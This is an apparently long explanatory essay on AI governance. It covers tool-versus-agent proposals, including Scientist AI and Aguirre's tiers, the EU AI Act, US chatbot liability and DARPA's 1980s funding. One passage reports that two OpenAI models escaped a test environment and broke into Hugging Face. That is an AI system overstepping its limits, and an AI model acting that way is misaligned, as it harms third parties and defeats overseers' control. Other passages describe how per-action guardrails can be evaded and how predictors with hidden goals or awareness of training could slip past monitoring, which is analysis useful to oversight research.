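The best reply to these critics is that rejecting a model does not make decisions fair. When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said this was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. In its October 2023 response to the city's audit office, the municipal government argued that giving up algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable, because it would mean ignoring their benefits (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

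A model is also easier to audit in some respects. Researchers can run it again on the same application with one detail changed, which they can't do with a caseworker who remembers the first version. Software keeps a complete record of its scores. Studies in psychology and medicine have generally found statistical predictions to be at least as accurate as expert judgement, although most tested outcomes that are easier to verify than whether an application deserves investigation.

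However, a city does not need a model to check its caseworkers. Amsterdam measured their bias by comparing the people they flagged with the results of the investigations, and it could repeat this every year. It could also investigate a small random sample of applications to find out what caseworkers miss, though this would mean investigating some innocent people. By 2020 councillors had already asked how the city prevented bias in handling welfare applications, and the city responded in a letter that year (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). After the pilot the city promised a report on caseworkers' biases, but it had postponed the report several times by the time the journalists published their investigation.

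## Proposals to build AI only as a tool

Amsterdam's welfare model only suggested whom to investigate, and employees decided what to do about each suggestion. Some researchers want to keep even the most capable AI in an advisory role like this. The debate mixes a description with a recommendation. The description is that AI systems are tools, or will be unless someone deliberately makes them into something else. The recommendation is that people should build tools and not agents, which take actions towards a goal over many steps with little human direction. Some early advocates of tools held both views. More recent advocates keep the recommendation but expect companies to build agents unless somebody intervenes.

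### From Licklider to tool AI

In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership called man-computer symbiosis. He had logged his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for example by finding data and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this routine work while people set the goals and judged the results. Douglas Engelbart turned a similar idea into a research programme with his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, and his laboratory later invented the computer mouse. Licklider, who joined the Pentagon's research agency that year, became one of Engelbart's early funders, so in this case the framing clearly came before the funding. But Licklider did not think people should build only tools. He expected machines to eventually outdo the human brain at most things, and saw the partnership as a stage that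 might last 10 years or 500.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the modern case for building AI as a tool in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the danger of superintelligent optimisers. He wrote that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then shows the user the result, whereas an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Because programmers can separate the calculation from the action, Karnofsky thought that even a very capable AI could run as a tool and would have no reason to trick anyone. He also thought this should be the default picture of how such an AI would work.

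Separating planning from action leaves some of the danger in the planning. A plan may score well because of a side effect that its summary doesn't mention. *Tools want to become agents* adds that an AI asked for the most effective plan might recommend putting itself in charge, since it may be the most capable resource its user has. The user can refuse, but would then have to accept a plan that scores worse.

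### AI as many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that researchers usually imagined superintelligence as the mind of a rational agent. He preferred to start from how people produce AI systems, through research and development, and the tasks those systems perform. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) summarises his framework as a set of AI services that each deliver a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time.

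If the task were to design a bridge, for example, one service might propose designs, another might calculate loads and a third might estimate costs, and an engineer would choose between the results. None of the services needs a goal that outlasts its task. The system as a whole is general because it can keep developing new services, and Drexler expected AI to automate much of that development.

*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of workshop slides by Drexler, calls his approach "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The description has held up only in part. Developers combine AI models with search engines, calculators and other specialised software, but they have also built general-purpose models that can do all the jobs in the bridge example, so someone has to impose the boundaries between services. That gives researchers a reason to study how to divide up tasks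 and how to make one component check another. Buyers or regulators would also have to insist on the boundaries when a single system without them is cheaper.

### Why competition favours agents

The best-known reply to Karnofsky is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, first published in 2016. Branwen begins by arguing that users want results more than advice. People look up a route because they want to get somewhere, and they would rather not have to drive themselves.

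Requiring a person to approve every action also slows the system down, and the relative delay grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes five minutes to prepare an action and a person takes five minutes to check it. The check doubles the total time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, each action takes 5.5 minutes with the check and half a minute without it, so a company that keeps the check would take 11 times as long as a rival that drops it.

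Human checks may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Branwen writes that by about 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes. The table shows how checks can stop helping when a reviewer stops half of an AI's bad actions but also rejects 2% of its good ones.

| Per 1,000 proposed actions | Early AI | Improved AI |
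|---|---|---|
| Bad actions proposed | 100 | 10 |
| Bad actions that pass review | 50 | 5 |
| Good actions rejected | 18 | 20 |
| Total mistakes with review | 68 | 25 |
| Total mistakes without review | 100 | 10 |

Review prevents 32 mistakes with the early AI but adds 15 with the improved one. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Review is still worthwhile with the improved AI if a bad action does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. This is easily true of a system that could delete a hospital's records, but rarely true of one that books restaurants.

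Branwen's more original argument is that acting makes an AI better at learning. Suppose engineers want to know at which of 1,000 temperatures a material first fails. If they choose each test based on the previous result, they can halve the range every time and finish in 10 tests. If they instead receive the results in random order, they will need about 667 on average to see the two temperatures on either side of the failure point. Branwen finds similar gains when AI systems choose which data to train on, which parts of an input to focus on or how long to compute. He adds that an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

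The economic half of this argument is stronger than the half about learning. Software that picks the next temperature makes a choice, but it need not prefer that the material fail early. A tool can therefore have much of the learning advantage without pursuing goals in the outside world. An agent could decline to act, but training is not guaranteed to produce one that declines when it should. Branwen accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks "the pressure will always be there".

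### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the most developed recent proposal, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They define agency by three properties: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ability to act on the world. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so they want to build one that is highly intelligent but has no goals and can do little except answer questions.

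Scientist AI combines a world model, which proposes theories that explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Bengio and colleagues compare the world model to the rules of Go, which fit on a page, and the inference machine to the large neural network needed to play the game well. Scientist AI would learn the "rules" from data, then generate its own examples to train the network that answers questions.

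The inference machine should average over all plausible theories instead of choosing one. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the observed data. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to state the theory. Suppose theory A takes three more bits to state than theory B, so its prior is an eighth as large, but it makes the data four times as probable. A then gets a weight of one third and B two thirds. If a proposed experiment has a 30% chance of causing harm under A and a 0.3% chance under B, the weighted average is 10.2%, whereas a system that relied only on the more likely theory would estimate 0.3%.

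Even a system that only makes predictions could have a reason to influence the world. If developers rewarded it for being right in the long run, it might learn to make events more predictable. Some predictions also make themselves true. If an AI forecasts a bank's collapse, depositors may withdraw their money, while a forecast that the bank will survive may keep them calm. Either forecast could therefore prove accurate, and an AI with a hidden goal could choose between them. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would train the AI on a fixed set of data, give it no feedback from the effects of its answers, and let it keep no memory between questions. They could also ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That removes the AI's influence on the outcome it is predicting, although the forecast may be wrong once someone publishes it.

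Scientist AI could help researchers choose experiments, but its other main use, as a guardrail, depends on agents existing. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. This partly answers Branwen's point about delay, because software can check an action much faster than a person can. But a guardrail that considers each action separately could miss risks that add up. For example, if it blocks only actions with more than a 1% chance of causing harm, an agent could take 1,000 actions that each carry an independent 0.1% risk, with a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. The guardrail also has to be at least as capable as the agent, so its developers have to keep up with the leading companies.

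The 2025 paper describes a simple way to turn Scientist AI into an agent. A user can repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer and report what happened. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone cannot prevent this, and call for legislation and international treaties.

### A mathematical argument and public money

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), published by LawZero, presents a formal case for Scientist AI's safety. Its argument begins with the training data. Software would convert a sentence such as "this drug is safe" into a record that a particular person wrote it. The AI would then have to estimate separately whether the drug is safe, so it would learn to explain what people say instead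 of imitating them. The paper specifies what this conversion must achieve but does not provide a finished method.

The main result is an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The predictors that training might produce can be grouped by their score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins to favour some predictors over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million.

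These numbers are only illustrative, because Bengio and colleagues have not measured either quantity. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to understate danger on many questions in a coordinated way. If a disaster required ten false reassurances, each with an independent chance of one in ten, the probability of getting all ten would be one in ten billion. But a neural network uses the same parameters to answer every question, so a single flaw could make it understate the danger of a virus in all ten answers. The probability might then be closer to one in ten. They argue that *C* is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. This is a good reason to think that training would not systematically favour dangerous predictors, though it could still favour some by accident.

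The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build around the predictor. Yet LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes "agentic extensions" as the direction of its current research.

The papers on LawZero's research page either set out the design of Scientist AI or report experiments on existing models, and none describes a working version. In one experiment, researchers disturbed language models' internal calculations for a particular sentence, and the models could often identify which one. Some could also learn to tell random noise from dropout, a disturbance that developers use in training. The researchers suggest that a model might use such a signal to detect that it is being trained. This would be a reason to distrust tests of today's models, but it is not evidence that Scientist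 AI would work.

Funding has grown much faster than results. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The Gates Foundation gave a grant in August 2025, and the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the launch funding at $40 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, so the governments' commitment could be worth more than seven times the launch funding.

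The idea of non-agentic AI existed long before LawZero received this money, and some of the same people were involved. The Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, one of LawZero's first donors, had a conversation with Karnofsky in 2011 that led to the idea of tool AI. Karnofsky also co-founded Open Philanthropy, another early donor. But Bengio says in LawZero's launch statement that he changed direction in 2023 because private laboratories were advancing so quickly. Fear of losing control of AI could have led him to many kinds of safety research, and the distinction between predicting and acting helps to explain why he chose non-agentic AI.

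### Aguirre's test for dangerous combinations

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, directs the Future of Life Institute, which was also one of LawZero's first donors. He would rely more on law than on a new design. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments judge AI systems by three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it can do many tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is highly intelligent and a self-driving car is autonomous, but both are narrow.

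Aguirre considers the combination of all three properties the most dangerous, and calls systems that avoid it "Tool AI". The rules he proposes get stricter the more of these properties a system has. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

| Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
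| Strong in one | No requirements | A safety case for some uses |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | A safety case guaranteeing limited risk, and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
| Above the computing limit | Banned | Banned |

The computing limit is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training, or 10²⁰ per second when the system runs. Aguirre chose the first figure because it was more than anyone had used by early 2025. Governments could enforce the limit through the few companies that make advanced chips. These companies could build in features that reveal a chip's location or require regular permission to keep computing. The ban would last until an international agreement lifted it. Aguirre thinks the United States and China would both have to decide against building superintelligence.

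He admits that the limit would weaken over time. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, developers could do with 10²⁷ operations after three years what would originally have taken nearly 16 times as many.

Aguirre also proposes strict liability for developers of systems with all three properties, who would have to pay for damage even if they had not been careless. They could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. This would give companies a financial reason to build tools even before regulators had agreed on detailed standards. The proposal would direct research towards specialised systems, secure chips and mathematical proofs that software will stay within certain limits, such as always allowing a person to shut it down.

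The phrase about what someone could easily make a system do closes an obvious loophole, but it may also cover Scientist AI. A successful Scientist AI would be general and intelligent, and its designers explain how a user could turn it into an agent. If its developers published the model for anyone to run, a regulator might reasonably put it in the same category as an agent. If they offered it only through a service that blocked such use, the case for calling it passive would be stronger.

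Aguirre's test is a poor guide to harms that tools cause. Smart Check was narrow, left decisions to employees and was probably no better than a caseworker, so his tiers on their own would have placed no requirements on Amsterdam's use of it. Aguirre does discuss companies that use AI to manipulate people or concentrate power, and he expects other rules to deal with less acute risks.

### Personal agents on the market

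At the end of 2026, leading AI companies sell personal agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things for customers. Karnofsky's default picture has therefore failed as a forecast. Drexler's has done somewhat better, since a personal agent is also a service, but an agent with permanent access to someone's email is hardly limited to a bounded task. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that companies make AI more agentic because users want it and it is good business, which is what Branwen predicted.

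The commercial success of agents does not refute the recommendation to build tools. Customers buy agents because they expect to benefit, and they have little reason to consider the risk to everyone else. If Branwen is right about competition, a company that sells only tools will lose business to one that sells agents, so anyone who wants tools to prevail needs rules that bind both companies. Aguirre accepts this and therefore proposes liability and computing limits. Evidence that the market favours agents supports his claim that voluntary restraint will fail, but it does not establish that agents are dangerous enough to justify the restrictions.

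Aguirre writes that people want useful tools and do not want AI that replaces them, but many people evidently also want software that acts for them. Under the test he proposes, a personal agent that matches human experts across many tasks would need government approval before training. Customers would lose something they already use, whereas in 2012 a preference for tools would have deprived the public of almost nothing. Aguirre concedes that his plan would also delay some medical advances.

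The guardrail is the most practical part of these proposals for a government that will not restrict agents this tightly, because customers could keep their agents. Canada and Germany can pay for the research without banning anything. But a guardrail helps only if companies install it and accept its refusals, and a company that switched it off would have the same advantage as one that dropped human checks.

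## The EU AI Act and the idea of AI as a product

Aguirre would regulate AI systems by what they can do, whereas the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mostly regulates them by their intended use. The Act writes the tool framing into law by treating an AI system as a product that the company selling it must make safe for that use. This works fairly well for software with one task, but legislators had to write separate rules for models that can do thousands of tasks.

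### How European product-safety law works

A company that wants to sell toys, lifts or medical devices in the EU must first show that they are safe. The law sets general requirements, and European standards organisations work out the technical details. If the company follows a "harmonised standard", authorities presume that its product meets the requirements that the standard covers. The company then checks the product against the requirements and documents the results, a process called conformity assessment. For some of the riskier products, an outside organisation called a notified body must take part. The company then signs a declaration, attaches the CE marking and can sell the product in every member state. National market surveillance authorities can test products already on sale and order a recall.

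Much of this depends on the product's intended purpose. A blade is acceptable in a kitchen knife but not in a toy. The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". Advertisements count as well as the manual, so a company can't call its software a filing system in the instructions and market it as a way to find the best candidate.

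Providers of high-risk systems must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The legal version of the tool framing is therefore stricter with companies than the everyday version, in which people tend to blame whoever misused the technology, as the FrameWorks Institute found.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed applying this system to AI in April 2021. The EU had regulated products in roughly this way since the 1980s, so the framing was available long before AI became a priority. The EU's legal powers explain the choice at least as well as this precedent does. Under its treaties, the EU can harmonise rules for the internal market but has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so a law about products was the kind it could most easily pass.

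The proposal sorted AI systems into tiers. An official overview, the European Commission's *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk:

| Level of risk | Example | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring | Ban |
| High | Software that ranks job applicants | Product-safety duties before sale |
| Limited | Chatbots | Users must know that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No special duties |

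### A CV-screening system

Suppose a company sells software that compares 500 applications with a job description and gives a recruiter the best 20. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, treats such software as high-risk even if the recruiter can overrule it, because the ranking is the main basis for the decision. Other recruitment software gets different treatment:

| What the software does | Status under the Act |
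|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter | High-risk |
| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Helps an applicant tailor a CV to a job | Outside the high-risk category |

The company selling the ranking software, which the Act calls the provider, must first identify how the software could harm applicants and reduce those risks. One foreseeable misuse is that a busy recruiter never opens the other 480 applications. The provider must also examine its training data for bias and document its assumptions about what the data measure. If the software learned from past hiring decisions, the provider would have to acknowledge using those decisions as a proxy for suitability, a weakness the software would share with Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model.

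The software must keep logs, and its instructions must state its accuracy and the metric used. The provider must design it so that a person can understand its limits and can ignore its ranking or stop it.

The provider then assesses its own product. For employment software, the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out a procedure that does not involve a notified body. The provider signs the declaration, adds the CE marking, registers the system in an EU database and keeps the paperwork for ten years. It must repeat the assessment if it later makes a substantial change it had not planned for. An employer may therefore buy CE-marked CV-screening software that nobody outside the seller has examined.

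The employer, called the deployer, must also follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it is using the system. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision. But a private employer does not normally have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha explains in her 2025 commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, that this duty falls on public authorities and on companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices.

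### Models without a single purpose

One language model can do all four recruitment jobs in the table, and its maker cannot list every other use that customers will find for it. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems by intended purpose, so it had no obvious place for a general-purpose model. It contained no rules for such models, although OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, which could write, translate and summarise, since 2020.

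National governments were already negotiating about general-purpose AI when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. A week later they agreed a position that postponed the detailed requirements. ChatGPT made it much harder to leave those requirements vague. During 2023 the governments and the European Parliament settled on a separate chapter with duties for the models themselves.

The original logic still applies to whoever gives a model a high-risk purpose. If an employer pastes 500 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best 20, it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose and can become the legal provider of a high-risk system. It would then need documentation about a model it did not train. The rule is sensible for a software company that builds a recruitment product on somebody else's model, but a small shop could hardly follow it.

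All providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports that Commission guidelines apply these duties to models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train.

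Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the text brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

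The model's purpose does not affect this calculation. Legislators used computing power as a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Like Aguirre's computing limit, this proxy becomes less reliable as training gets more efficient. The Commission can therefore add smaller models to the class, and a company can argue that its larger model does not belong there.

Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control among the risks. Loss of control, the central worry of the optimiser framing, entered a product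 law because the intended-purpose rules could not deal with general-purpose models.

### The code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. Companies that sign the copyright chapter agree to respect website owners' machine-readable requests not to collect their content, and to try to prevent output that infringes copyright.

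The safety and security chapter, which applies only to systemic-risk models, is much more demanding. A company must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, test the model against that level and send the Commission a report before release. In most cases it must also use independent evaluators. It must report an incident within two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption, and within ten days if someone dies.

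OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission indicated that companies that did not sign could expect more scrutiny (Euronews, 2025). However, signing does not give a company the presumption of conformity that a toy manufacturer gets from following a harmonised standard. Signatories also set their own limits for acceptable risk, whereas the law limits how much lead a toy manufacturer can put in its paint.

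### Criticism of the product approach

In a 2022 opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards argued that AI is unlike a finished factory product because many companies shape it and it affects people differently in each setting. She also objected that the draft Act gave the people affected almost no rights. The final Act partly addresses this objection by giving people a right to complain and a right to an explanation, and by requiring some deployers to carry out a rights assessment.

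The Act is also open to Maas's objection about risks during development, because it exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Yicai journalist 高 (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post.

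It is unclear whether the exemption covers such a test. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory, and presumably no model OpenAI sells is intended for breaking into other companies. Under a literal reading, a test that escapes the laboratory by accident might therefore count as exempt laboratory work, even though it did damage in the real world.

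Another difficulty is applying the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, as engineers do, to fundamental rights. If CV-screening software treats 9,990 of 10,000 applicants fairly and rejects ten because of their ethnic origin, its failure rate is 0.1%, which might be acceptable for a minor fault in a kettle. But under discrimination law, each of the ten has a claim, and fair treatment of the others is no defence. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that this definition is compatible with fundamental rights if assessors first consider how a system's purpose could harm those rights. This helps to decide which systems need strict rules, but it does not give providers an acceptable number of discriminatory rejections.

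It was also unclear who would identify breaches of rights. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) lists as an open question what part market surveillance authorities should play. These authorities have long experience with dangerous goods but much less with discrimination.

Assessing products one at a time can also miss the effects of many people using the same product. Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten use the same software and it misreads her CV in the same way each time, the chance is 30%. A test of the software would find the same error rate in both cases. The systemic-risk rules cover large-scale harm, but only from the most advanced models.

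The main defence of treating AI as a product is that product law sets out what a particular company must do before anyone gets hurt, and gives an existing authority the power to check. A maker of surgical robots already has a quality system and a notified body, so it can add AI-specific risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour to procedures its staff understand. A general principle that AI should respect human dignity would give its engineers much less guidance. This argument is strong for AI inside products that the EU already regulates, but weaker for hiring software, which had no comparable system of inspection before the Act.

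### Delays and amendments

Standards came late, and many governments were slow to appoint authorities. The deadline for telling the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance was August 2025, but only eight member states had done so by March 2026, according to 高.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules (Euronews, 2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the delay law in July 2026.

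| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

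CV-screening software on sale before December 2027 can generally stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Most software changes often, so any one product may not stay exempt for long. But the exemption gives sellers a reason to launch early and postpone improvements.

The amendment also relies more on intended purpose when defining a safety function. An AI component performs one only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, which excludes components meant only for convenience or efficiency. But a provider can't avoid the rules just by describing a component differently, because the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people. The European Union further extended the product approach by moving the AI requirements for machinery into the existing machinery law.

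By contrast, the new ban on intimate images depends partly on what a system can do, whatever its maker intended. It applies even to an image generator sold for advertising if users can predictably and repeatedly make such images with it and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, access models, order corrective measures and fine a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

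The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details of their recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. So the Commission is at least asking about harm during testing, although it is still unclear what the exemption means.

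Checking the answers will be harder. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the evaluation unit has 36 staff. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and supporters including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify figures such as computing use and test results. This is good advice, because a company that underreports its training computation could avoid the systemic-risk duties.

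### Chatbots as products in liability law

In the United States, the idea of AI as a product has come up in liability law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let a mother sue the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app that her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This was an early ruling, and no appeal court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue developers over defective designs.

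A liability claim starts from an injury that has already happened, so the court does not need a complete list of the chatbot's purposes. It can ask whether a safer design would have prevented this death. Liability therefore suits general-purpose systems better than sorting them by intended purpose, but it helps people only after they have been harmed, and only if they can prove what caused the harm.

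The EU has also extended product liability to software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The new rules cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination, so they would not help an applicant whom a CV-screening system rejected because of her ethnic origin. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such cases easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

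## US military funding of AI research since 1983

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes. Governments influence these systems mainly by funding their development, and in the United States that funding has also supported much of the field's ordinary research. Beusmans and Wieckert write in *Computing, research, and war* (1989) that the military had provided most of the support for American AI research since about 1960.

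Through the Strategic Computing Initiative, DARPA tried to advance every technology needed for machine intelligence at once. The agency spent about $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, on top of its existing budget for computer research. Roland and Shiman (2002) give a detailed history in *Strategic Computing*. DARPA commissioned their work but withdrew its funding before they had finished, and never gave them complete access to its records. They filled many of the gaps with interviews and with papers from former employees' attics and garages.

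### Japan and the Soviet Union as reasons to spend

The idea came from Robert Kahn, who had helped to design ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and had run DARPA's computing office since 1979. Kahn thought that chip design, parallel computing (in which many processors work on a problem at once) and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that budget cuts in the 1970s had left talented university researchers short of money. In the autumn of 1981 he proposed a large research programme to DARPA's new director, Robert Cooper.

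That October, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers with human-like intelligence. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn justified his plan by competition with Japan and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". Yet when Kahn and Cooper visited Japan, they concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. Cooper used the threat anyway, later admitting, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies."

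In the next draft, from May 1983, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the main rival. This suited the Reagan administration, which was rapidly increasing military spending. The three fields of research stayed the same, which suggests that Kahn used the rivalry to win support for the programme but wanted it for other reasons. But the rivalry did affect how much money was on offer. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, warned Cooper that Japan would do to computers what it had done to cars. He urged DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million it was requesting for the first year.

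### Three military applications

Cooper did not think Congress or the armed forces would pay for better computing in general, so he wanted the plan to promise specific machines by specific dates. Kahn objected that nobody could predict the results of basic research. He compared the demand to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out. While Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had the computer scientist Lynn Conway rewrite the plan. The result, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), presents three military applications that would "pull" the technology forward:

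| Application | Service | What it was meant to do | AI research it would drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | Cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Vision |
| Pilot's associate | Air Force | Help a combat pilot with navigation, aircraft systems and tactics | Speech |
| Battle management | Navy | Assess enemy forces, then suggest and simulate strikes | Natural language |

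All three applications also needed expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA chose these applications partly for political reasons, since it wanted a mix that would involve every military service.

The plan also makes a practical case for more adaptable computers. It describes a recent conflict in which four aircraft approached a computer-controlled radar in a group, then suddenly flew off in different directions. The radar followed the middle of the group and lost all four. The solution was simple, but the soldiers at the radar could not change its program. Specialists had to write and test new software in their home country and fly it out, which took several days.

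The applications narrowed the research. Kahn's first proposal listed 16 AI topics, the May draft had 12, and the final plan had only the four that the applications required. Some topics were merely relabelled, such as text comprehension, which fit under natural language. Still, a researcher with a new idea about AI now had a better chance of funding if it could improve a vehicle's vision or help a pilot talk to an aircraft.

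DARPA planned to spend $295 million in the first three years, but only $48 million (16%) of it on the applications, despite their prominence. The basic technologies would receive $159 million (54%), and infrastructure such as research computers and networks $79 million (27%). The agency expected spending on applications to grow quickly later in the decade, but the plan had changed by then.

### Why the plan changed

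The applications depended on technology that did not yet exist. For example, DARPA estimated that the land vehicle would need an expert system that had about 6,500 rules and could apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied at most 100 a second. The vehicle also needed far better vision software, and computers fast enough to run it but small enough to fit on board.

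A plan of this kind can fail even if most of the research succeeds. If an application needs five new technologies, each with an independent 70% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five will be ready is 17%. A programme that funds the same five fields without making one application depend on all of them will probably produce three or four successes.

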